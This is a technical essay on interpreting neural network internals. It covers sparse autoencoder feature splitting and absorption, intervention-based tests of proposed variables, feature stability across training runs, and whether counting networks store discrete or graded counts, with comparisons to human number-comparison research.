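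Researchers studied the first letters of words in the language model Gemma-2-2B, because the correct answer is known for every word. In one autoencoder, the concept "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and one for lower-case l. They detected such splits by training a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and looking for a jump in accuracy.

Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, since both latents are still easy to recognise. But it can mislead someone looking for variables. A network that stores colour and shape separately, with three values each, needs six directions. A large enough dictionary could instead have nine latents, one for each combination. Every label, such as "red circle", would be correct, but the list would not show that the network has two variables that can change independently.

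Absorption is harder to notice. One latent in the third layer seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. That second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the probe for "starts with S", but the latent was so strongly active that it supplied about as much of the concept as the main latent normally would. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S. When the researchers first took out the part of its direction that carried "starts with S", removing the rest had no significant effect.

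This happens because training pushes total activation down. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the state for the word "short" is their sum. Two separate latents reconstruct this state with a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points along the sum needs only √2, or about 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the single latent, and the general "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

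Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data that had four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever both were present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in autoencoders with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

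Someone who uses a latent to monitor a model for bias or deception could therefore miss cases without any warning. Labels taken from a latent's direction can fail to reveal the same gap. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, consider explanations based on observed behaviour superficial, and train a language model to describe a latent from its decoder direction. But in the artificial example, the general latent's direction was exactly right and the gap was in the encoder. A description of the direction would therefore be correct about what the latent adds to the hidden state but wrong about when it is active.

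Later autoencoder designs reduce the problem without clearly solving it. According to *HiPACE* (2026), the 2025 benchmark SAEBench, which includes tests for absorption, found that "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best at moderate levels of activity. Researchers still usually measure splitting and absorption on first letters, as *Tree SAE* (2026) does in proposing a hierarchical dictionary. There is therefore less evidence about absorption for concepts without known correct labels.

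Accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) fitted autoencoders 200 times to artificial data with known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no fit recovered all the features. The fits also didn't show the clean merging of two features that theory predicts, so real dictionaries may fail in less orderly ways than the "short" example suggests.

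### Dividing the inputs by whether the interpretation works

A label that fails on some inputs may still be accurate on others, but the average score over all inputs doesn't show which. Li and colleagues describe a four-step method that uses swaps to find the inputs for which a proposed variable holds.

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, with DAS or another method.
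3. Swap between every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the program's output. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. Finding the largest group exactly would usually take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and adds one input at a time. The best group becomes the "target bucket". The search can continue among the remaining inputs, and whatever is left at the end forms a bucket of failures.
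4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. It can use properties that a person has labelled, or features from a sparse autoencoder.

In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as who filled the cup. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement, but the model's internal state could instead carry the person's name. Suppose the source asks about its first statement and the target asks about its tenth. After the state is copied from the source to the target, the model should name the person in the target's first statement if the state carries a position, or the person in the source's first statement if it carries a name.

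Li and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state at the last position in layer 15, using 512 prompts. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The target bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and most failures involved the fourth to the ninth. When a classifier selected inputs using only the statement's position, IIA on those inputs was 90%. With autoencoder features instead, it was 98%, which suggests that position is not the only thing that determines where the interpretation works. A classifier can also raise IIA by accepting fewer inputs, so researchers should report how many it accepts. The evidence supports calling the variable a position for statements near either end of this kind of list.

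The fourth step matters because a search for successes will always find some. If the same 24% of links were scattered at random among 512 inputs, we would expect more than a hundred groups of seven inputs in which every pair is linked. A useful boundary must therefore predict success on inputs not used in the search.

Even then, a subspace can score highly within a bucket without holding the concept. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that held the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was only 14.3%, but the method found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the subspace captures a few coarse language groups. But a swap with no effect also passes whenever both cities share a language, so a subspace that has no effect on the answer would produce the same kind of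 buckets. Scoring each bucket only on pairs for which the program predicts a *different* answer after the swap would rule this out. The result for positions is less open to this objection, because its target bucket mixes several positions and most swaps within it should change the answer.

The method also requires a task and a hypothesis to start from, and Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with one variable. Large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact.

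### Stability across contexts, prompts and training runs

A label is stable across contexts if it predicts the feature's activity and effects in different kinds of text. Neuron 221 in BERT fails this test. A label is stable across prompts if the feature's effects persist when the same task is reworded. Stability across training runs means that the feature appears again after training with a new random seed, and any claim of it must specify whether the network itself was retrained or only the tool that found the feature.

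These kinds of stability support different claims. Calling a neuron "the song-title neuron" without qualification requires stability across contexts. A claim about how a model performs a task requires stability across prompts. The experiment on cities did not test this, since each pair of inputs used the same sentence with a different city. Someone who wants to control one model with one known direction doesn't need the direction to reappear in another training run. But claiming that networks of this kind learn a count requires training several networks, as Grant and colleagues did. Claiming that an autoencoder has found the network's own units requires retraining the autoencoder on the same network.

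The last claim often fails. Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the hidden state rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

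More recent work suggests that unstable features are a distinct group. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if the direction of some feature in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones.

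However, the unstable features as a group covered much the same subspace in every run. Two runs can divide the same subspace along different axes, which makes each axis a poor candidate for a variable. The whole subspace may still be a good candidate, so a researcher should label and swap it as a unit.

Feature stability also depends on how many latents the autoencoder uses for each state. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 latents, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single run predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which features would be stable, so researchers may be able to screen features without retraining many times.

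A feature can be stable but incorrectly labeled, or unstable despite having a plausible label. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also received plausible explanations.

### Features without a human name

Some researchers doubt that a right label always exists. A loop counter in an ordinary program has an exact job, but it may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output, and someone who examined only the inputs that raise it might find nothing they have in common. Human concepts also divide the world in more than one way, and no fact determines whether "dog" or each breed should count as the basic unit. A network could even play legal chess without any part that represents the rule for knights, if many small mechanisms together produce the right moves.

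One reply is that a label doesn't have to be an everyday concept. "Number of responses still to come" describes the Count by its role in a program, and we can test that description with swaps even if nobody sees a theme in the inputs. In the chess case, if no part of the network behaves like a variable for the knight's rule, the same test should fail, and we should conclude that the proposed variable doesn't exist.

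This supports individual labels, but not the hope that a long enough list of named features would explain a whole network. Even if many features have familiar names, the rest may not. The inputs that activate a feature most strongly also may not reveal its role, because that role depends on what the rest of the network does with the feature. For a feature like the loop counter, a researcher therefore has to propose the program before looking for the variable.

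## Discrete and graded variables, and the errors each predicts

A network could match Up-Down by holding a continuous quantity instead of a separate state for each whole number. The readout would round this quantity when the network produces a token, and most swaps would still succeed. Grant and colleagues looked at which swaps failed in one of their counting networks and concluded from the pattern that the count is partly graded.

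### What makes a variable discrete

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction to explain what makes a device digital or analog. Nelson Goodman gave one account in *Languages of Art* (1968), and Lewis restated it for numbers in *Analog and Digital* (1971). A system of marks is differentiated if we could in theory determine exactly which marks are copies of each other and which number each one represents. It is dense if, between any two marks that aren't copies of each other, there could be a third that is a copy of neither. Printed digits are differentiated. The height of the liquid in a thermometer is dense if every height represents a different temperature.

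A computer stores each entry of a neural network's hidden state with a limited number of bits, so the possible states have tiny gaps between them and are never strictly dense. (Lewis notes a similar problem with liquids, which consist of molecules.) Density therefore isn't a useful test for neural networks, and it is more useful to ask whether small differences between states affect what the network does.

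Lewis's own definitions are easier to apply. He starts with a physical quantity *B* and a series of transition points, and defines a variable *U* by which points *B* has passed:

*U* = 0 if *B* < *a*₁, 1 if *a*₁ < *B* < *a*₂, and so on up to *n* − 1 if *B* > *a*ₙ₋₁

*U* is differentiated if *B* doesn't take values at or near the transition points. Suppose a network stores its count along one direction, with transition points at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. The positions 2.9 and 3.1 then both represent 3, and the count is differentiated if the network never produces a state at or near any transition point.

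Under John Haugeland's 1981 definition, a digital device must be able to write and read its symbols with complete and reliable success, rather than to some degree of accuracy. In a network, earlier computation writes the symbols and the readout reads them.

Together these accounts give two conditions for a discrete variable:

- **Separation.** The states that real inputs produce fall into separate classes with gaps between them.
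- **Tolerance.** Differences within a class make no difference to what the network does.

A network can meet either condition without the other. Its states might cluster tightly around whole numbers while the readout still responds to small differences within a cluster, or they might spread evenly along the scale while the readout rounds them.

Grant and colleagues' study of an LSTM with 20 neurons provides some evidence about separation. They used a linear map to find one direction for the Count and one for the Phase, and plotted the hidden states along each. During the demonstration, the Count moved in roughly whole-number steps. But every sequence contains a whole number of tokens, so even a fully graded quantity would move in such steps if each token added the same amount. The Phase is more interesting because the program gives it only two values. It stayed close to −1 during the demonstration,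 but during the response it also varied somewhat with the Count. This variation would make the Phase graded only if the readout responds to it. The variation may also come partly from an imperfect map, since swaps along these directions succeeded only 82.6% of the time for the Count and 84.7% for the Phase.

The values of a discrete variable can be ordered along a scale. Lewis describes an analog computer that represents the number 137 by a resistance of 137 ohms. The resistance could come from a contact that slides along a wire, or from a switch that adds 1-ohm resistors one at a time. With the switch, the values are separate, but the computer is still analog because larger numbers have larger resistances. Lewis reserves the word "digital" for representations made of several parts that each take only a few values, like the digits of a numeral. A network could likewise represent a count with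 a separate state for each number, ordered along a line. Finding the states in order is therefore not evidence that the network uses values between them.

### Discrete tasks and outputs

A network can perform a discrete task and produce discrete outputs without using a discrete internal code. The counting task is discrete because a sequence contains a whole number of tokens. The output is discrete because the researchers score the most likely token at each step. Suppose a network stores 3.2 after three demonstration tokens, subtracts 1 for each response and stops when the value falls below 0.5. The value drops to 2.2, 1.2 and then 0.2, so the network stops after three responses. A network that starts from 2.8 also stops after three, so both give the correct count without storing a whole number.

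Small differences may also affect the network's probabilities without changing its most likely answer. If the stored value is *c*, let the probability of the end marker be:

*P*(end) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(10(*c* − 0.5)))

The probability of the end marker is 99.3% when *c* is 0, 95.3% when it is 0.2 and 73.1% when it is 0.4. The end marker is the most likely token each time, so IIA does not distinguish the three states. But if the network samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will fail to stop about 27% of the time when *c* is 0.4. The count is discrete with respect to the most likely token but graded with respect to the probabilities, so anyone who calls it discrete has to specify which behaviour they mean.

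The method of analysis can also impose classes on a continuous code. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) converts hidden states into symbols by vector quantization, which replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list. The paper acknowledges that the symbols may partly reflect the method's tendency to draw boundaries through a continuous distribution, just as sorting people into ten height bands would produce ten classes. It recommends looking for clusters in the original vectors, for example by estimating how densely they fill different regions. Using a longer list of symbols wouldn't show whether the code is discrete, because it might only divide the same structure more finely.

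Some variables are graded because the property they track is graded. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, point out that most interventions on language models have targeted discrete features such as grammatical number. They studied verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours one sentence structure over another, such as "gave the child a book" over "gave a book to the child". They found a direction for verb bias in steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden state. Moving the vectors along this direction towards chosen values systematically shifted the model's preferences between structures. With a variable like this, a researcher has to set a value on a scale and check how far the behaviour moves, since there is no list of separate values to swap.

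### Why the average score can't settle the question

Suppose one network fails on 20% of swaps at every count from 1 to 20. Another never fails at counts from 1 to 10 but fails on 40% of swaps at counts from 11 to 20. If each count occurs equally often, both have an IIA of 0.80, even though only the second network fails more often at large counts.

When counts don't occur equally often, the average can also make the second network look much better than it is. To create a swap, Grant and colleagues chose the number of objects *N* at random from 1 to 20 and then chose one of the *N* demonstration tokens or *N* response tokens. For a count *c* from 1 to 19, the sampling procedure implies:

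*P*(*c*) = (1/40) × (Σ 1/*N* for *N* from *c* to 20 + Σ 1/*N* for *N* from *c* + 1 to 20)

The first sum covers the demonstration and the second covers the response. Of the copied states, 15.5% have a count of 1, 14.9% have a count above 10, and about 0.1% have a count of 20, which occurs only at the end of the longest demonstration. With these proportions, the network that fails on 40% of swaps with large counts would have an IIA of 0.94, while the one that fails equally often at every count would still have 0.80.

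The GRUs' IIA for the Count was 0.946. They could have failed on 40% of large counts and still had this score, but the score alone doesn't show whether they did. A researcher therefore needs to report failures separately for each count.

### What different kinds of noise predict

Suppose a network stores a count *n* with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 0.05*n*, and then rounds to the nearest whole number. It makes an error when the noise moves the value by more than 0.5, which is 0.5/(0.05*n*) = 10/*n* standard deviations. The error rate is therefore:

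*P*(error) = 2 × (1 − Φ(10/*n*))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At a count of 5, the threshold is 2 standard deviations and the error rate is about 5%. At a count of 10, the threshold is 1 standard deviation and the error rate is about 32%. At a count of 20, they are 0.5 standard deviations and about 62%.

Errors that grow with the count may suggest a graded code under some assumptions about noise but not others. The following table compares four cases, each with an error rate of about 5% at a count of 5.

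| How the count goes wrong | Error at 5 | Error at 10 | Error at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a scale, noise proportional to the count | 5% | 32% | 62% |
| Position on a scale, independent noise added at each step | 5% | 16% | 32% |
| Position on a scale, same noise at every count | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Separate states, 1% chance of a failed update at each step | 5% | 10% | 18% |

In the second case, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the count, because independent errors partly cancel. In the third, a network stores the count on a continuous scale, but its errors don't depend on the size of the count. In the last, the count is always in one of a set of separate states, but errors still grow with its size, because the chance of at least one failed update after *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

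Whether errors grow with the count doesn't establish whether the network stores the count as a graded or a discrete variable. The shape of the growth could in principle distinguish the two, but a researcher would need precise error rates at many counts and a good reason to assume a particular kind of noise. For example, if the amount of noise can vary, the error rate can double between counts of 10 and 20 in three different ways.

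The trained networks also differ from all these examples in having no random noise during testing, so the same sequence always produces the same hidden state. A network with noise equal to 5% of the count would fail on about 31% of ordinary trials with 1 to 20 objects, whereas the counting networks fail on less than 1%. Their ordinary counting is therefore much less noisy than that, and the disturbance that causes failures after a swap must come mainly from the swap itself.

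### Which swaps failed in the counting networks

Grant and colleagues used an orthogonal map to swap the Count in a GRU with a 128-dimensional hidden state, which they had trained on the main version of the task. They grouped the results by source count, target count and the difference between the two. Swaps failed more often when the counts were larger and when they were further apart. IIA declined fairly smoothly in both cases.

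By contrast, they would expect a fully discrete variable's errors to be spread evenly across values, so they call the network's variables "graded" or "symbol-like". The finding helps anyone who wants to control the network identify less reliable swaps, but it is weaker evidence that the network's count has meaningful values between whole numbers.

One alternative is that the swap didn't transfer the whole count. Suppose the learned subspace contains 95% of the count and the other 5% lies in directions that the swap leaves alone. If the source's count is *m* and the target's is *n*, the combined state will have a count of:

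0.95*m* + 0.05*n* = *m* + 0.05(*n* − *m*)

Suppose a swap moves the count only 95% of the way to its new value, and the readout rounds to the nearest whole number. Copying a count of 18 into a state with a count of 14 gives 17.8, which rounds to 18, so the swap succeeds. Copying 18 into a state with a count of 2 gives 17.2, which rounds to 17, so the swap fails. Swaps fail whenever the two counts differ by more than 10, even though the readout completely ignores small deviations. If the missing 5% varies somewhat from one state to another, failures will become gradually more common as the difference grows, instead of starting suddenly at 10.

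This explanation requires the count's values to lie in order along a line, but it doesn't require the network to use the values between them. It would also explain part of the effect of size, because most targets have small counts, so a source with a large count is usually further from its target.

Two other results make incomplete transfer plausible. Switching from an orthogonal map to a general linear one removed more than four-fifths of the GRUs' failures on the Count in the same networks. The linear map may have done some of the computation itself, but the failures clearly depend on the map. Networks with larger hidden states also tended to have a higher IIA. Grant and colleagues speculate that the subspaces of different variables are more likely to be at right angles in a larger space, and so easier for an orthogonal map to separate.

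Another possible explanation is that the network learned to handle small counts more accurately because they are more common in training. Every training sequence passes through a count of 1, but only about one in 16 reaches a count of 20. The map's training data is also skewed toward small counts. Of the 10,000 swaps used to train it, we would expect about 1,550 to copy a count of 1 and only 12 or 13 to copy a count of 20. Grant and colleagues raise both concerns and say that the imbalance in the networks' training may have caused the larger errors at large counts, but they did not test this.

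The design of the test may contribute too. To measure the effects of size and distance, the researchers built a separate set of swaps covering many combinations of source and target counts. After each swap, they added 1, 4 or 12 more demonstration tokens before the trigger. In their ordinary swaps, they limited the number of added tokens so that the count wouldn't exceed 20, but they don't mention such a limit for this set. Without one, copying a count of 15 and adding 12 tokens would require 27 responses, more than the network ever produced in training, and it could fail because of the unfamiliar length.

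The scoring rule also makes long continuations harder, because every remaining token has to be right. Suppose the swap causes a 0.5% chance of an error at each token. The trial then fails 1.5% of the time when two responses and an end marker remain, and 10% of the time when there are 20 responses instead of two. This increase does not depend on how the network stores the number.

The result also may not apply to other networks. The published breakdown covers only GRUs. The LSTMs had an IIA of 0.993 on the same task, which means about seven failures in every 1,000 swaps. Grant and colleagues used 1,000 swaps for testing, and finding a clear relationship between failures and counts in the LSTMs would take many more.

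### Size and distance effects in people

Grant and colleagues compare their result to two well-known effects in human judgements of number. When people decide which of two numbers is larger, they are slower and make more mistakes when the numbers are close together (the distance effect) and when both numbers are large (the size effect). Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked whether people compare digits in the way they compare physical quantities, or by recalling stored answers or performing a digital computation such as counting the steps between them. They proposed that response time grows with:

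log(larger number / (larger number − smaller number))

With natural logarithms, this expression is 0.12 for 1 and 9, 0.69 for 1 and 2, and 2.20 for 8 and 9. Comparing 1 with 2 is therefore harder than comparing 1 with 9, and comparing 8 with 9 is harder still.

Only the size effect resembles the GRU result. A larger difference between two numbers makes them easier for people to compare, because they are less likely to be confused, but it made swaps in the network fail more often. These findings don't contradict each other, because a swap replaces one number with another, and the intervention has to make a larger change when the numbers are further apart. A closer equivalent to the human distance effect would be if failed swaps tended to produce nearly the right number of responses, which IIA doesn't measure.

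The usual explanation of the human effects is a graded code called the analog number system, but several experiments have cast doubt on this explanation for written numbers. In this code, each number produces a noisy quantity, with noise proportional to the number's size, and people confuse two numbers to the extent that their noisy quantities overlap. Both effects then follow from the ratio of the numbers. If the human effects did require such a code, a similar size effect in a network would at least suggest that the network uses one too.

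Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016) proposed a discrete alternative in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*. In their account, the mind stores each number as a separate node in a network, much as it might store words. The size effect arises because people see small numbers more often and so process them faster. The distance effect arises from associations between nodes or between numbers and the ideas of "small" and "large".

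To test this, the researchers taught people unfamiliar symbols for the numbers 1 to 9 and had them compare pairs. For 14 participants, every symbol appeared equally often, and they showed a distance effect but no detectable size effect. For 13 others, small numbers appeared more often, as they do in everyday life, with 1 about ten times as common as 9. These participants showed both effects. The samples were small, so the first group may have had a size effect that went undetected. But the size effect also differed significantly between the groups, which is direct evidence that frequency matters, and the same imbalance in frequency affects the counting networks.

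The distance effect for written numbers may not depend on their values. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, taught 19 people symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, leaving out the numbers in between. If the effect depends on value, 3 and 7 should be easy to tell apart because they differ by 4. If it depends on how often each symbol is the larger of the pair, they should be as hard to tell apart as any other neighbours, because 3 is larger in 40% of comparisons and 7 in 60%, the same difference as between other neighbours. Response times fitted the second explanation better (an *R*² of 0.790, against 0.543), although error rates fitted both equally well. An ordered set of discrete items can therefore produce a smooth distance effect without an underlying graded quantity.

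In an older computer model by Verguts and colleagues, as Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova describe it, each number has its own node and also activates neighbouring nodes up to a fixed distance away. The model produces a size effect only if some numbers occur more often than others. Verguts and colleagues regarded it as an analog code, but Krajcsi and colleagues argue that it can equally be described as discrete nodes whose activation spreads to their neighbours, so the same behaviour is compatible with both descriptions.

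When people compared sets of dots in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* (Krajcsi and Kojouharova, 2026), leaving out a range of quantities did not strongly influence the distance effect, although it had for symbols. Changing how often each quantity appeared left the distance effect unchanged. It altered the size effect in response times but not in error rates, and this influence faded over the session. If frequency had altered a single ratio-based code, both effects should have changed. The researchers conclude that people do use such a code for dots, and that frequency acts through an additional mechanism.

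If the size and distance effects both come from the ratio, people with a strong size effect should also have a strong distance effect. Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026), in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, found this relationship for dots but not, overall, for two-digit numbers or decimals. But among participants who individually showed both effects clearly, the two were correlated even with written numbers. The authors caution that the effects may not be measured reliably enough to settle the question.

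It isn't clear which human task is the better comparison for the counting networks. The networks receive repeated tokens, which are more like dots than digits, but they have to respond exactly, as people do with written numbers. Either way, the human experiments show that a size effect can have more than one source, and that researchers can distinguish the sources by varying how often each number appears and checking which effects change as a result.

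### Controls for the counting networks

The easiest control is to balance the swaps, both those that train the map and those that test it. A researcher can choose the source and target counts directly, using every combination equally often, instead of picking random positions in random sequences. If the size effect disappears, it probably arose because the map was trained on too few large counts.

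Balancing the network's own training is harder. A sequence that reaches 15 has passed through every smaller count, so no mix of lengths can make large counts more common than small ones. But a researcher can train some networks mostly on short sequences and others mostly on long ones, and compare their errors. If the size effect comes from how often each count appears in training, it should be weaker in the networks trained on long sequences. Adding tokens that raise or lower the count by 10 would balance the counts better, but it would also change the task.

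The effects of count size and of the distance between counts also need separate tests. Copying a count of 5 into a state with a count of 3 involves the same difference as copying 15 into a state with a count of 13, so comparing the two isolates the effect of size. Swaps between different sequences with the *same* count are especially informative, because incomplete transfer of the count can't explain why they fail. The researcher should keep the total count within the range used in training and match the number of responses required after the swap by adding demonstration tokens after the smaller count. For example, a swapped count of 5 followed by ten more demonstration tokens requires the same 15 responses as a swapped count of 15 followed immediately by the trigger. The first continuation is still longer overall, so it is best to score only the number of responses.

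Recording the actual number of responses after each failed swap would help most, since the possible explanations predict different mistakes:

| Explanation | Expected mistakes | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that grows with the count | Too many and too few responses about equally often, with larger errors at larger counts | Balance the data; the size effect should remain |
| Too little experience with large counts | Larger or more frequent errors at rare counts, in no particular direction | Change how often each count appears; the errors should follow |
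| Incomplete transfer of the count | A shift towards the target's original count | Swap between states with equal counts; these errors should disappear |
| A fixed risk of error at each token | More failures in longer continuations | Match the number of tokens that remain; the size effect should disappear |

More than one explanation may be right, in which case each control would remove only part of the effect. The researcher should also repeat the tests with several maps. If failures still increase with size under every map that can transfer the count accurately, they are more likely to come from the network.

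A size effect that survives all these controls would still have two possible explanations. The network might store the count as a continuous quantity and use the values between whole numbers, or it might have a separate state for each number, with neighbouring states close enough that a disturbance sometimes turns one into the next. Both explanations predict near misses, and both can predict more of them at large counts if the states for large numbers lie closer together relative to the disturbance. Swaps between real sequences are not enough to distinguish the two, so the researcher also has to place the network in a state between two numbers and observe what it does.

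## Testing values that lie between symbols

The most direct way to put a network's internal state between the states for two numbers is to mix those two states. A researcher can also swap or round away the small differences that already exist among states with the same value, or add new differences as noise. All four methods test whether differences within a class of same-value states affect the network's behavior, but each can give a misleading answer in its own way.

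### Mixing two states

Suppose one run of a counting network has reached a count of 3 and another a count of 7, both during the demonstration. The researcher forms the mixture:

*h*(α) = *h*₃ + α*P*(*h*₇ − *h*₃)

*P* selects the part of the difference that lies in the count subspace, so everything else stays as it was in *h*₃. The researcher increases α from 0 to 1 in steps, gives the network the trigger at each step and counts the responses. The number may jump from 3 to 7, or it may pass through 4, 5 and 6. The probability may also shift gradually from stopping after three responses to stopping after seven, with the two about equally likely halfway along.

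Which of these happens depends largely on how the states are arranged. If the states are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the midpoint is 0.71 from the states for 3 and 7 but 1.22 from the states for 4, 5 and 6, so a readout that picks the nearest state will jump from 3 to 7. If the states are evenly spaced along a straight line, the midpoint is the state for 5. Grant and colleagues saw something close to the second arrangement in a GRU. When they plotted its hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most, the states moved along a line during the demonstration, jumped sideways at the trigger and returned along a parallel line during the response.

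A mixture of 3 and 7 in this network should pass through 4, 5 and 6 whether the count is discrete or graded, because it passes close to states that real sequences produce. Mixing neighbours such as 3 and 4 is more informative. If the count is discrete, the network should behave exactly as it does at 3 until α reaches some boundary, and exactly as it does at 4 after that. If the count is graded, its behaviour should change gradually.

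A sudden change in the output can still come from the readout. Take the readout from the previous section, where the probability of the end marker is 1/(1 + *e*^(10(*c* − 0.5))) when the stored count is *c*, and start two networks at 3.4:

| Network | Start | After 1 response | After 2 | After 3 | Probability of the end marker after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the fraction | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 73.1% |
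| Restores the nearest whole number | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.3% |

If we look only at the most likely token, both networks switch from three responses to four when the starting count passes 3.5, even though only the second network has a discrete count.

Output probabilities reveal the difference here, but they can also turn a gradual change into a step. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the difference between the logits of two answers rises evenly from −10 to 10 as α goes from 0 to 1, the probability of the second answer climbs from 10% to 90% while α moves only from 0.39 to 0.61. The researcher should therefore look at the logits too, and also decode the count at intermediate points, after each response in a recurrent network or after each layer in a transformer. The readout does the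 rounding if the fraction lasts until the end, while the network restores the count itself if the fraction disappears early.

Mixtures can also be states that no input produces, so a jump may reflect how the network handles unfamiliar states. Their length can be unusual too, since the midpoint of two equally long vectors at right angles is 29% shorter than either.

### Stable regions in language models

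Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mixed whole hidden states in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2 and OLMo families. They took the states *A* and *B* that two prompts produce at the last position after the first layer, put a mixture into the run on the first prompt and measured:

*d*(α) = ‖*F*(*A*) − *F*(*A* + α(*B* − *A*))‖

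*F* gives the hidden state at the same position after the last layer. In Qwen2-0.5B, one pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", with one ending in "very" and the other in "in". The distance stayed almost flat, jumped, and then stayed flat again. For a second pair, about a dusty book and a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the distance rose in nearly a straight line.

Softmax can't explain the jump, because the measurement comes before the model computes any logits. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. The layers after the first produce the jump, so the result shows that these layers suppress small differences in their input, not that the first layer stores two separate states.

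Janiak and colleagues also used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the curves became steeper with training, so the models learn the regions. Larger models also had steeper curves. When the researchers mixed states after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

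They interpret the straight line for "mist" and "dust" as a sign that both states lie in the same stable region. This is hard to judge from the plots, which show each distance as a fraction of *d*(1), the total change for that pair. The two states may well share a region if that total is small, but a graded variable would produce a straight line with a large total. The size of the total matters for numbers because the states for 3 and 4 may be more alike than those for "very" and "in".

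*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) controls for some of these problems in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The paper moves each state around a circle centred on the origin, which keeps its length constant, and measures how fast the output of a block of layers changes with the angle. The output changed slowly near each natural state and quickly between two of them. This barrier of rapid change was generally absent between artificial states with similar statistics. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, so the barriers aren't a side effect of moving between any two vectors.

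In Llama, they also found separate low-speed regions, or basins, for English, Chinese and Greek. If these basins affect behaviour, moving an English state to the slowest point of the Chinese basin should produce Chinese text more reliably than adding the same vector to every state. It did, by a small margin. On English Wikipedia text, 10.6% of top predictions were recognisably not Chinese, compared with 11.2% when adding the same vector at the best fixed strength. On other web text, the share was 6.6%, compared with 8.2%.

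Language is therefore a good candidate for a discrete variable in this model. The evidence for numbers is much weaker. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar states, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, to have a more complicated geometry and perhaps to lie on a continuous surface. The states for neighbouring counts could resemble those for different languages or those for one word in slightly different contexts, and we can only find out which by testing counts.

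### Swapping states that share a value

The Count is 3 after five demonstration tokens, the trigger and two responses, and also after nine demonstration tokens, the trigger and six responses. If the count is discrete, swapping the count subspace between these two runs should change nothing, including the probabilities. This test doesn't require the researcher to construct a halfway state.

IIA would not detect a difference as small as the one between stored counts of 3 and 3.2, so the researcher has to compare probabilities or logits.

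The same test could show whether the Phase is discrete in the previous section's LSTM with 20 neurons, where it varied somewhat with the Count during the response. A researcher could copy the Phase from a response state with a count of 16 into one with a count of 2. If the output doesn't change, the Phase may still be discrete.

A subspace that has no effect on the output passes the same-value swap test perfectly, so the researcher should also run swaps between *neighbouring* values. If these have the effect the program predicts, and the average change from same-value swaps divided by the average change from neighbouring-value swaps is near 0, the result supports a discrete variable.

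A higher ratio may mean that the count is graded, or that the subspace also contains part of another variable, such as sequence length. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher can plot the change in the log-odds of the end marker against the difference between source and target along the count direction. With the readout above, a graded count that is 0.2 higher lowers the log-odds by 2, and one that is 0.1 higher lowers them by 1. If the changes instead follow sequence length, even between states at the same point on the count direction, the subspace probably contains more than the count.

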